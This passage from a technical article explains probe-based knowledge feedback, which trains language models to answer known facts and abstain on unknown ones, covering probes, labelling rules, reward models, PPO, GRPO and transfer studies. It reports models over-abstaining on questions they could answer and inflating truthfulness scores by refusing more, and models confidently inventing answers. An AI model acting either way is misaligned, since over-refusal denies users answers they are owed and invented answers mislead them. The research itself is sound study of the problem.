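# Reinforcement learning from probe-based knowledge feedback in language models

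## What the method tries to teach a model

Reinforcement learning from probe-based knowledge feedback trains a language model to answer the factual questions it can get right and to reply "I don't know" to the others. The numbers a model computes while reading a question carry information about whether its answer will be correct, and a small classifier called a probe can extract that information. Researchers use the probe's output to decide which replies to reward during training.

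In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write questions from Wikipedia articles, including "Who directed the film House Arrest?" The answer is Harry Winer. A model that didn't learn this in training might reply "Chris Columbus directed House Arrest", which is false but reads like a true answer, or "I don't know who directed it". The first reply is a hallucination and the second is an abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and treats it as a spectrum that includes hedged and partial answers. A model may also have reason to abstain because the question is ambiguous or an answer could do harm, but knowledge feedback deals only with missing knowledge.

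Models often make up an answer when they don't know the real one. Liang and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often teaches models to give a plausible answer to every factual question, whether or not they know the fact. They also found that models trained on human ratings abstained on some questions beyond their knowledge but still invented answers to a significant share of them.

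### Four knowledge states

Liang and colleagues sort a model's replies by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether the reply reflects that. They count the model as having the knowledge if it consistently answers correctly when asked the same question several times.

| | Reply reflects the model's knowledge | Reply does not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the answer | State 1: "Harry Winer" | State 2: a wrong name |
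| Model lacks the answer | State 3: "I don't know" | State 4: a made-up name |

In State 2, the model gets the question wrong even though it has the fact. One cause is chance, because a model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. Another is an early mistake that the rest of the reply builds on. Both State 2 and State 4 count as hallucination, and a reader who sees only the wrong name cannot tell which state produced it.

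Training can move a model from State 2 to State 1 and from State 4 to State 3 without adding any knowledge. Rewarding honesty cannot teach a model a name it never learned, such as Harry Winer's, so moving from State 3 or State 4 to State 1 requires an outside source. This is usually retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system gives the model relevant documents before it answers. Knowledge feedback can therefore raise the share of correct answers by at most the share of State 2 errors, and it can at best turn State 4 errors into honest admissions.

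A model can also over-abstain, replying "I don't know" when it has the answer. The four states have no separate category for this. By definition it would fall under State 2, although it isn't a hallucination. Any training that rewards abstention risks causing it. In their survey, Wen and colleagues report that two 2024 studies, one by Cheng and colleagues and one by Brahman and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on example refusals made it too cautious. Both groups reduced the problem by training on comparisons between replies. Wen and colleagues add that such comparisons can also cause over-abstention if the data lean towards refusing.

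### Hidden states, probes and rewards

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden state and written h. A token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so the hidden state of a question's last token depends on the whole question.

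A probe turns a hidden state into a probability. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The researchers fit only the weights w and the offset b, using questions with known labels, and leave the language model unchanged. If w · h + b is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88. A question-level probe reads the question alone and predicts whether the model can answer it. An answer-level probe reads a question together with an answer and predicts whether that answer is correct. The question-level probes of Liang and colleagues were right more than 85% of the time in most set-ups, before the model began its answer. So the hidden states contain information about whether the model can answer, even when its replies are wrong, and the training aims to make the replies reflect that information.

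Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply. A common way to get one starts from preference pairs: two replies to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give any reply y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y). For each pair, training lowers the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

If the reward model scores the better reply 2 and the worse one 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the better reply's score relative to the worse one's.

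The model that the researchers want to improve is called the policy. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) has the policy write replies, scores them, and makes the highly scored ones more likely in small steps. A usual form of the goal is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and replies, π is the policy, π₀ is the same model before training, and KL measures how much π differs from π₀. The factor β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

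GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several replies to the same prompt with one another. Reply i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and replies with a positive advantage become more likely. Say a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the policy gives three wrong directors for House Arrest and one "I don't know". The mean is −0.75, the abstention gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong name gets about −0.58. Had all four replies been wrong names, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. A model that never abstains is therefore hard to teach abstention by this route.

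### The pipeline

The original method runs in five steps.

1. Label the questions. Researchers put each question to the model several times and score how well the replies agree with a reference answer or with each other. Consistently correct replies make a question "known", consistently wrong ones make it "unknown".
2. Fit the probe on the hidden states of those questions, with the known and unknown labels as targets.
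3. Build preference pairs. The probe's score helps to decide whether an answer or an abstention should win. Liang and colleagues add it to three text-similarity scores in a tool named DreamCatcher.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs.
5. Train the policy against the reward model with PPO.

Some methods skip steps 3 and 4 and use the probe's score directly as the reward.

The method follows reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and a reward model learns their preferences, but it replaces the human raters with an automatic judgement. This is partly to save money and partly because a rater can check whether an answer is true but cannot tell what the model could have answered. Liang and colleagues had to label the data separately for each of the five models they trained, because each model has its own gaps in knowledge.

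They published the method in January 2024 as Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback, or RLKF. Two months later, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the same name for a different method in *Rejection Improves Reliability*. They also build preference pairs automatically and train with a reward model and PPO, but they use no probe. Instead, they sample several answers to each question. When they can check the answers, they rank answering above refusing if every answer is right, and refusing above answering if none is. When they cannot check, they go by whether more than half of the samples agree. The names "probe-based RLKF" and "sampling-based RLKF" distinguish the two methods, but they differ less than these names suggest, since the probe-based method also samples answers to label the questions used to train its probe.

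### Four ways of counting

Take N questions, of which the model answers N_c correctly and N_w wrongly and abstains on N_r. Xu and colleagues define three measures that recur throughout this literature, and the abstention rate follows from the same counts:

- Accuracy = N_c / N
- Precision = N_c / (N_c + N_w)
- Truthfulness = (N_c + N_r) / N
- Abstention rate = N_r / N

Suppose a model answers all ten questions it is given and gets five right. After some training, it answers four correctly, answers three incorrectly and abstains on three. Its accuracy is now 40% (4/10), its precision about 57% (4/7), its truthfulness 70% (7/10) and its abstention rate 30% (3/10). It makes two fewer errors than before but loses one correct answer to over-abstention. The table compares this model with three others on the same questions.

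| Behaviour | Correct / abstained / wrong | Accuracy | Precision | Truthfulness | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 5 / 0 / 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Abstains with some skill | 4 / 3 / 3 | 40% | 57% | 70% | 30% |
| Abstains exactly when it would be wrong | 5 / 5 / 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Abstains on everything | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0% | undefined | 100% | 100% |

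A model that answers "I don't know" to every question scores 100% on truthfulness, the same as an ideal model, but it is useless. A rise in truthfulness therefore means little unless we also know how accuracy changed.

A model can score higher on truthfulness by refusing more questions, without getting better at recognising which ones it would get wrong, and this can happen without any training. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model from Meta, on arithmetic questions and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They ran each test once with no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) and once with a cautious one. On GSM8K, the cautious prompt raised truthfulness, the share of questions answered correctly or refused, from 26.2% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell from 24.6% to 10.4%. The abstention rate therefore rose from under 2% to about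 54%. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, fell from 25.0% to 22.6%. It would have risen if the model had been refusing the questions it was likeliest to get wrong, so its refusals were no better than chance at picking out those questions. On the arithmetic questions, precision rose from 37.8% to 43.7%, which suggests a little skill in choosing when to refuse.

To keep blanket refusal from winning, the same authors weight truthfulness by the share of questions answered and accuracy by the share refused:

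Reliability = (1 − N_r/N) · truthfulness + (N_r/N) · accuracy

The four models in the table score 50%, 61%, 75% and 0%.

The scoring rule a designer chooses also sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If only accuracy counts, guessing never lowers the score, so a model that maximises its score should always answer. With 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p is above one half. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to two thirds.

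### How often leading models guess

Current models differ enormously in this habit. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to get right, so it differs from one minus precision. The model above with four correct answers, three abstentions and three errors has a hallucination rate of 3/6, or 50%, while one minus its precision is 43%.

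On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same benchmark but guessed more often than its predecessor, so knowing more facts had not made it better at declining to answer when it didn't know.

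The benchmark's net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, can be used to estimate what these rates mean for a user. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 of every hundred questions correctly and about 5 wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, must answer about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 is more knowledgeable, but about one in five of its answers is false, compared with roughly one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon.

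## Training the probe: labels, position, layer and classifier

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record. If one set of labels marks the questions a model answered correctly once, and another marks those it answers correctly every time, probes fitted to the two sets will predict different things, even with the same hidden states and classifier. Training a probe therefore starts with a rule for labelling questions. Researchers then choose the token and layer to take the hidden state from, and the classifier to fit to it.

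### Labels from repeated answers

Liang and colleagues probed five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set in training): two sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen and one of Ziya-reader. They used the questions and reference answers that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia articles, in English and Chinese, and labelled the questions separately for each model.

1. The model writes five answers to each question.
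2. Each answer gets three consistency scores. One is the overlap between its words and those of the reference answer. Another is the cosine similarity of the two texts: a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The last is the answer's average similarity to the model's other four answers, because a model tends to repeat a fact it knows and to vary one it makes up.
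3. The researchers normalise the scores and add them up.
4. Answers above the 65th percentile of the total count as correct, and answers below the 35th percentile count as incorrect. Those in between count as neither.
5. A question is "known" if all five answers are correct and "unknown" if all five are incorrect. Any other question gets no label.

In a hypothetical example using the question about the director of House Arrest, each score runs from 0 to 1, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same person and 0.4 if they name different people. The cuts fall at 2.0 and 1.2.

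| The model's five answers | Total score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Harry Winer" five times | 3.0 each | Known |
| Five different wrong names | 0.8 each | Unknown |
| "Harry Winer" four times, "Chris Columbus" once | 2.85 for each correct answer, 0.8 for the wrong one | None |
| "Chris Columbus" five times | 1.4 each | None |

The bottom row is a side effect of adding agreement and correctness. A model that always gives the same wrong name gets the full agreement score, which can lift its answers out of the lowest group. The unknown questions will therefore tend to be ones on which the model's guesses vary, and the probe's training data may include few false beliefs that the model repeats every time.

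The probe is neither trained nor tested on the unlabelled questions, which make up at least 30% of the total. A known question needs all five of its answers above the upper cut, and only 35% of answers are, so at most 35% of questions can be known. The same limit applies to unknown questions. The unlabelled share rises above 30% when a question's answers fall on different sides of a cut. The accuracy of over 85% that Liang and colleagues report therefore covers only the clearer cases. If a probe were right on 85% of those and no better than chance on the other 30% of questions, its accuracy over all questions would be about 75%.

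The cuts are also relative, so a label depends on how an answer compares with the model's other answers. If a model got only 20% of its answers right, the rule would still label 35% of them "correct", and at least three in seven of those would be wrong. If a model got 80% right, many right answers would be labeled "incorrect". Adding harder questions to the set would change the labels of the questions already in it.

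When the same researchers built the training data for their reward model, they replaced the two cuts with a single cut at the median. The only questions left without a clear label were those with answers on both sides of the median, which made up 8% to 10% of the data for each model. Because that data included the probe's scores, the researchers were using the probe on many questions that were less clear-cut than the ones they had trained it on.

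### Labels from an answer key

Labelling answers against an absolute standard avoids the problem of relative cuts. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put each question once to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and marked each answer right or wrong against the reference. The models always chose the most probable next token. This method labels every question, including the hard cases, but a single answer is a poor guide to a question that the model would get right half the time if it sampled its tokens. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as wrong.

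*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) labels a question unknown only if none of the model's six answers matches the reference or one of its alternative forms. A question with one correct answer in six therefore counts as known, whereas Liang's rule would usually leave it out. Abstentions, rather than made-up answers, accounted for 82% of the unknown group for the Llama model, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. A probe fitted to these labels mainly separates questions the model will abstain on from questions it will answer correctly. That is not much help in teaching abstention, since the model already abstains on most of the questions the probe would flag.

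Comparing an answer with a key is difficult because a correct answer can take many forms. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared exact text matching with a language model judge, Qwen2.5 14B, on questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The judge followed a fixed series of steps to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Exact matching recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. The judge recognised practically all of them, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct. Labels from exact matching would therefore mark many questions as unknown just because the model used a longer or shorter form of a name.

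Even with perfect marking, sampling reveals only what a model can say. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and on 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never gave the true answer in 1,000 attempts, but a probe scored it above every wrong one. Any rule based on sampling would label these questions unknown. That label is probably right for teaching abstention, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives.

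### Labels from fact checkers and stronger models

Answers to short questions can be labeled with an answer key, but a model's biography of a scientist can contain dozens of claims, and no key covers them all. Automatic fact checkers such as SAFE and FActScore split a text into single claims, search for evidence on each one and check it against that evidence. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe trained on labels from an external search classified claims better than asking the model "true or false" did, and better than a method that samples extra answers and looks for contradictions.

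For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. They point out that checking a text claim by claim is expensive, because a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and language model calls. Rewriting the text as separate claims also loses track of which tokens contain the error. They therefore had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, label names, dates and citations in the original text as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and counted the last two as hallucinations.

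To test the labels, the researchers had a person check 50 of the marked items, and that person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. They also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. If a model got 200 out of 1,000 names and dates wrong, Claude would, at these rates, flag about 161 of the wrong items and 126 of the 800 right ones, so about 44% of its flags would be mistaken. One remedy is to check each item twice. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept a verdict only when both checks agreed.

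These labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model could have answered correctly, so they suit an answer-level probe but not a question-level one.

### Which token to read

Liang and colleagues fit their probe to the hidden state of the question's last token, which the model computes before writing any of the answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes this from detection after the model has processed an answer. Reading only the question takes just one pass through the model, but every reply to a question gets the same score, so the probe cannot pick out the right answer from several.

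The answer's last token, though the obvious choice, may not be the best position for an answer-level probe. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) took hidden states at three positions and measured the AUROC of a simple probe at each. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.741 at the answer's last token, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct. It rose to 0.812 after a question asking the model to judge the answer, and was 0.818 just before the model replied. Asking for a judgement seems to make the model compute something that a probe can use.

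In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues also tried both approaches, presenting an answer either as the model's own reply or as a proposal for the model to check. The probe did about equally well with each. The experiments used a different classifier and only short factual answers, which may explain the disagreement. Asking for a judgement takes little effort, so it is worth testing on the model in question.

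Long texts have no single last token to use. Obeso and colleagues have their probe score every token and take the highest score within a name or date as the score for the whole item. They chose the maximum because an error is often in one part of the item, as in "born in 2002", where only the final digits may be wrong.

### Which layer, and which part of it

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention collects information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their results to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The hidden state after a layer is that running total, so it includes the contributions of all earlier layers.

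Liang and colleagues fitted linear probes to the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state at different layers of their five models, repeating each experiment ten times. Probes on the hidden state were the most accurate. Accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers, and with the hidden state it stayed high through to the output. The early layers had evidently not yet computed whatever separates known from unknown questions.

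Later work on other models found similar results for the early layers, but the depth of the best layer varied widely. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found it at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They picked each layer using trivia questions, and for most other subjects a different layer would have helped little. Arithmetic was an exception, and for Llama 3.3 70B the AUROC on simple sums was 0.835 at layer 76 and 0.979 at layer 32.

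The best layer also depends on what the probe predicts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, fitted probes to every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Probes for whether the model would answer correctly were most accurate in the middle layers. Probes for whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer kept improving up to the last layer, just before the model outputs its first word.

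Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option from the hidden state and compared them with the model's own choice. The probes' accuracy rose sharply after the middle layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 21 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 20. On five sets of ordinary knowledge questions, the probes ranged from 0.6 points worse than the model to 3.4 points better. This is a warning for knowledge feedback, because State 2 errors, where the model has the fact but gets the answer wrong, were rare in these tests outside trick questions and a few other areas such as reasoning.

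Trying many layers and reporting the best one also makes a probe look better than it is. Kazei notes that even if the hidden state contained no useful information, the best of 29 layers would probably beat a simple baseline slightly. The usual safeguard is to choose the layer on one set of questions and test the probe on another, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did with 10,000 trivia questions set aside for the purpose.

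### The classifier

The most common classifier is logistic regression, which fits the linear probe p = σ(w · h + b) by choosing the w and b that minimise the average over all training questions of

L = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

The label y is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one. If the probe predicts a probability of 0.88 that a question is known, the loss is about 0.13 when the question is known and about 2.1 when it is unknown, so confident mistakes have the largest influence on the weights.

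Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler method, the difference of means. They average the hidden states of the questions that the model got right, μ₁, and of those it got wrong, μ₀. The direction from one average to the other serves as the weights, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new question is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. With only two numbers per hidden state, suppose μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a question with h = (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its position along the line between the averages counts, and the 4 in the other direction makes no difference. This method needs little data. About 160 questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

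Logistic regression can fit its training data more closely than the difference of means, which can be a disadvantage. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred questions, many sets of weights separate the training examples by accident. Researchers limit this with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Kazei, who had 784 questions and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, first compressed each state to 16 numbers.

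The strength of the penalty also affects how well a probe carries over to new formats. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* trained probes on judgements in a yes/no format, then tested them on the same task with lettered options, A for one verdict and B for the other, in both orders. With a strong penalty, the AUROC was 0.84 on the yes/no format and 0.82 and 0.81 on the two lettered ones. With a penalty 10,000 times weaker, it was 0.79 on yes/no but only 0.69 and 0.62 on the lettered formats. Logistic regression approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows, so in this case the probe closer to that simpler method transferred better.

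Two kinds of larger probe are common. An attention-based probe suits a property that is spread over several tokens, such as the truth of a claim in the middle of a long answer. In its simplest form, it learns a vector q that decides how much each token counts:

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

p = σ( w · Σ_t a_t h_t + b )

Here h_t is the hidden state of token t, and the weights a_t sum to 1. If one token's score q · h_t is much larger than the others, the probe is almost the same as a linear probe on that token. Prasad and colleagues chose attention-based probes because a claim's truth depends on its context.

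The other kind changes the language model itself. Obeso and colleagues added LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to the layers below the probe. On long answers this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.87 to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the adapters can change what the model writes, so they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

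### Ranking, calibration and the cut-off

A probe can rank questions from least to most likely to be known, and it can also give each one a calibrated probability of being known. AUROC measures only the ranking. Suppose a probe gives three known questions the scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, and three unknown ones 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. The known question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a known and an unknown question, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

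With a cut-off of 0.5, however, this probe would classify all six questions as known and be right about only half of them. A cut-off of 0.7 would classify five of the six correctly. The scores are badly calibrated, since they average about 0.78 when only half of the questions are known. In a well-calibrated probe, about 70% of the questions with a score of 0.7 would be known. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the questions. Halving every score would change every probability but leave the AUROC the same.

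This happens in practice, especially when a probe is tested on a new kind of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on trivia questions for Ministral 8B and tested it on questions about which country a city is in. The AUROC was 0.840, but accuracy was 50.0% with the cut-off chosen on the trivia questions, compared with 77.4% for a probe and cut-off fitted to the city questions. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.835 and the accuracy 52.0%, compared with 94.3% for a probe and cut-off fitted to arithmetic. This is probably because all the hidden states in a new dataset shift in the same direction, so nearly every question falls on one side of the old cut-off while their order stays much the same. If so, a modest number of labelled questions from the new dataset could be enough to correct the cut-off without training a new probe.

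A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors at any cut-off a user would accept. The linear probes of Obeso and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87 on long answers. At a cut-off that falsely flagged 10% of the true items, the probes caught only 59% and 65% of the hallucinated ones.

Abstaining whenever the probe's score is below 0.5 requires a correct cut-off, using its probability as a reward requires calibration, and choosing the better of two answers requires only the right order. The labelling rule also affects calibration. Liang and colleagues fit their probe to the clearest known and unknown questions, so a probability of 0.88 means that a question resembles the clear known cases, not that the model will answer 88% of such questions correctly.

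### Do probes transfer to new questions?

Users' questions will rarely look like the ones a probe was trained on, so a useful probe must work on new datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained question-level probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on five other datasets without refitting. For comparison, they trained a classifier on OpenAI embeddings of the question text alone, and also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models.

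| Test questions | Probe on hidden state | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same type as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

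On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe, although it had no access to the model's hidden states. Some questions are harder than others, and their wording reveals this. A high score on the type of question a probe was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it has found anything specific to what the model knows. On birth years, cities and arithmetic, the text classifier did much worse than the probe, which suggests the probe had picked up something more general. Llama 3.3 70B, the one large model, scored higher on arithmetic with its stated confidence (0.913) than with its probe (0.835).

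On the maths word problems, all three methods performed close to chance. These problems require several steps of calculation, and success does not depend on knowing a fact. Probes trained on the word problems themselves reached about 66% accuracy, so the hidden states held some information about success, but the direction learned from trivia did not capture it. Probes trained on the narrower datasets mostly pointed in unrelated directions, and those trained on trivia, which covers many subjects, transferred best.

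Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only the question's wording is especially important when the dataset contains a shortcut. Many test sets combine easy older facts with events from after the model's training, so the known facts are mostly the old ones and a probe can succeed by detecting recent dates. Kazei built a set of 784 questions that also includes obscure older facts, which probably appeared in the model's training data but which it often gets wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points better than question features such as words, length, year and subject, a difference within the noise. On the obscure questions, it did slightly worse than those features.

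The probe for Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result, beating the question features by 21 to 25 points on two public question sets. It kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when applied to another dataset without refitting, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, since a larger Qwen model did little better than the small one. Kazei points out that the developers of Llama 3 had already trained their models to refuse questions that the models answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other two model families describe nothing similar. This fits the idea that such training makes the signal stronger and more general, though a comparison of three model families cannot establish it.

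Answer-level probes can also fail on a new dataset, though wording is less of a worry for them. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier given only the wording of true and false statements was close to chance on most of the datasets, and published probes transferred much better than it did. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), however, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and correct answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank hallucinations above correct answers. A probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was there, but in a direction almost at right angles to the one the first probe had learned. Training on three datasets together raised the AUROC on a held-out one by 23 to 42 points for the three chat models with published figures.

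Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured separately how different kinds of change degrade a probe, using four models that answered medical questions. Moving to another medical specialty lowered AUROC by about 0.03, and changing the writing style lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to a different dataset lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in another. Because the subject was medicine throughout, Mishra and colleagues suspect that a probe partly learns how a dataset is built.

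Answer length also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, with a gap under 0.05. On long answers, probes trained on short answers trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10. This is a drawback for knowledge feedback, since short questions with an answer key are by far the easiest to label.

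The reason for abstaining can also vary. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied questions that can't be answered from the information given. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems, and between two sets of questions about a passage. Transfer between maths and passages depended on the model and layer, and it failed in four of six models under a rule the researchers set in advance. Probes for missing information and missing knowledge may therefore need separate training data, even if the right reply in both cases is "I don't know".

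### Knowing the answer or recognising it

The training data for an answer-level probe can cause another problem. If researchers collect a model's answers and label them right or wrong, most of the right answers will come from questions whose answers the model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions whose answers it doesn't. A classifier could then score well by detecting whether the model knows the answer to the question, without using the particular answer given. It would give "Harry Winer" and "Chris Columbus" similar scores as answers to the same question.

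A probe whose score depends mostly on the question would be a seriously flawed reward. GRPO compares several replies to the same question, so the differences between their scores would be largely noise, and the advantages would reward replies more or less at random.

Gekhman and colleagues designed what they call knowledge-aware probing to avoid this. They kept only questions for which the model's most probable answer was correct, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. They used that answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled more answers, with a setting that makes unlikely words more common, until the model produced a wrong one. Because both examples come from the same question, the probe can separate them only by using the answer. They trained logistic regression on 2,000 questions and found that 1,000 did almost as well. The test questions shared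 no facts with the training set.

For each question, Gekhman and colleagues measured how often the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one, which is like AUROC within a single question. On average, the probe did 40% better in relative terms than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers did not train a comparison probe on ordinary marked answers, so it is unknown how much of this success came from the choice of training questions.

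One of their examples also shows that a probe can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even when a cut-off of 0.5 would reject them all. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma strongly preferred "BMW", probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe gave the two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", scores of 0.465 and 0.080, and scored every wrong answer below 0.080.

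Knowledge-aware training has a drawback for abstention. The wrong answers it uses are slips on questions that the model can answer, while the errors that honesty training most needs to catch are inventions about facts the model never learned. A probe trained on few such inventions may not give them low scores. A question-level probe such as Liang's separates known from unknown questions but cannot tell a slip from a correct answer.

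## Turning probe scores into preference pairs

A question-level probe gives one number per question, but a reward model learns from comparisons between replies. Liang and colleagues build preference pairs from rankings made by DreamCatcher, an open-source tool that scores a model's replies to each question, puts the question into one of three categories and ranks the replies by that category's rule.

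### Collecting the replies

DreamCatcher prompts the model in two ways. In normal generation, the prompt contains only the question, and the model writes several replies. In uncertainty generation, the prompt also asks for an answer that shows uncertainty or a lack of knowledge. The model therefore produces an "I don't know" in its own words for every question, even if it never abstains unprompted. The sampling-based method of Xu and colleagues relies on ordinary samples, and if none is a refusal, it uses one of 50 refusal sentences that ChatGPT wrote.

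The questions come from the same Wikipedia-based source as the probe's training data, with about 7,000 question-answer pairs each in English and Chinese. Liang and colleagues added some multiple-choice questions for variety.

### Four scores for each reply

Let G_i be the model's i-th normal reply, A the reference answer and Q the question, and let r stand for the list of numbers that represents a text. Three of the four scores are the ones that labelled the probe's training questions, and the fourth comes from the probe itself:

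- Similarity to the other replies = average of cos(r_Gi, r_Gj) over the other replies j
- Probe score = probe(r_Q)
- Overlap with the reference = (tokens the reply shares with A) / (tokens in A)
- Similarity to the reference = cos(r_Gi, r_A)

For the probe score, r_Q is the hidden state of the question's last token, while for the two similarity scores, r comes from a separate text-embedding model, bge-large. The printed formula for the first score averages over both i and j, which would give every reply to a question the same value. In the accompanying text, each reply gets its own value, and the example below follows the text.

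The overlap score divides by the length of the reference alone, so extra words in a reply don't lower its score. "Harry Winer directed the film" scores 1 against the reference "Harry Winer". The false reply "Chris Columbus directed it after Harry Winer turned it down" also scores 1.

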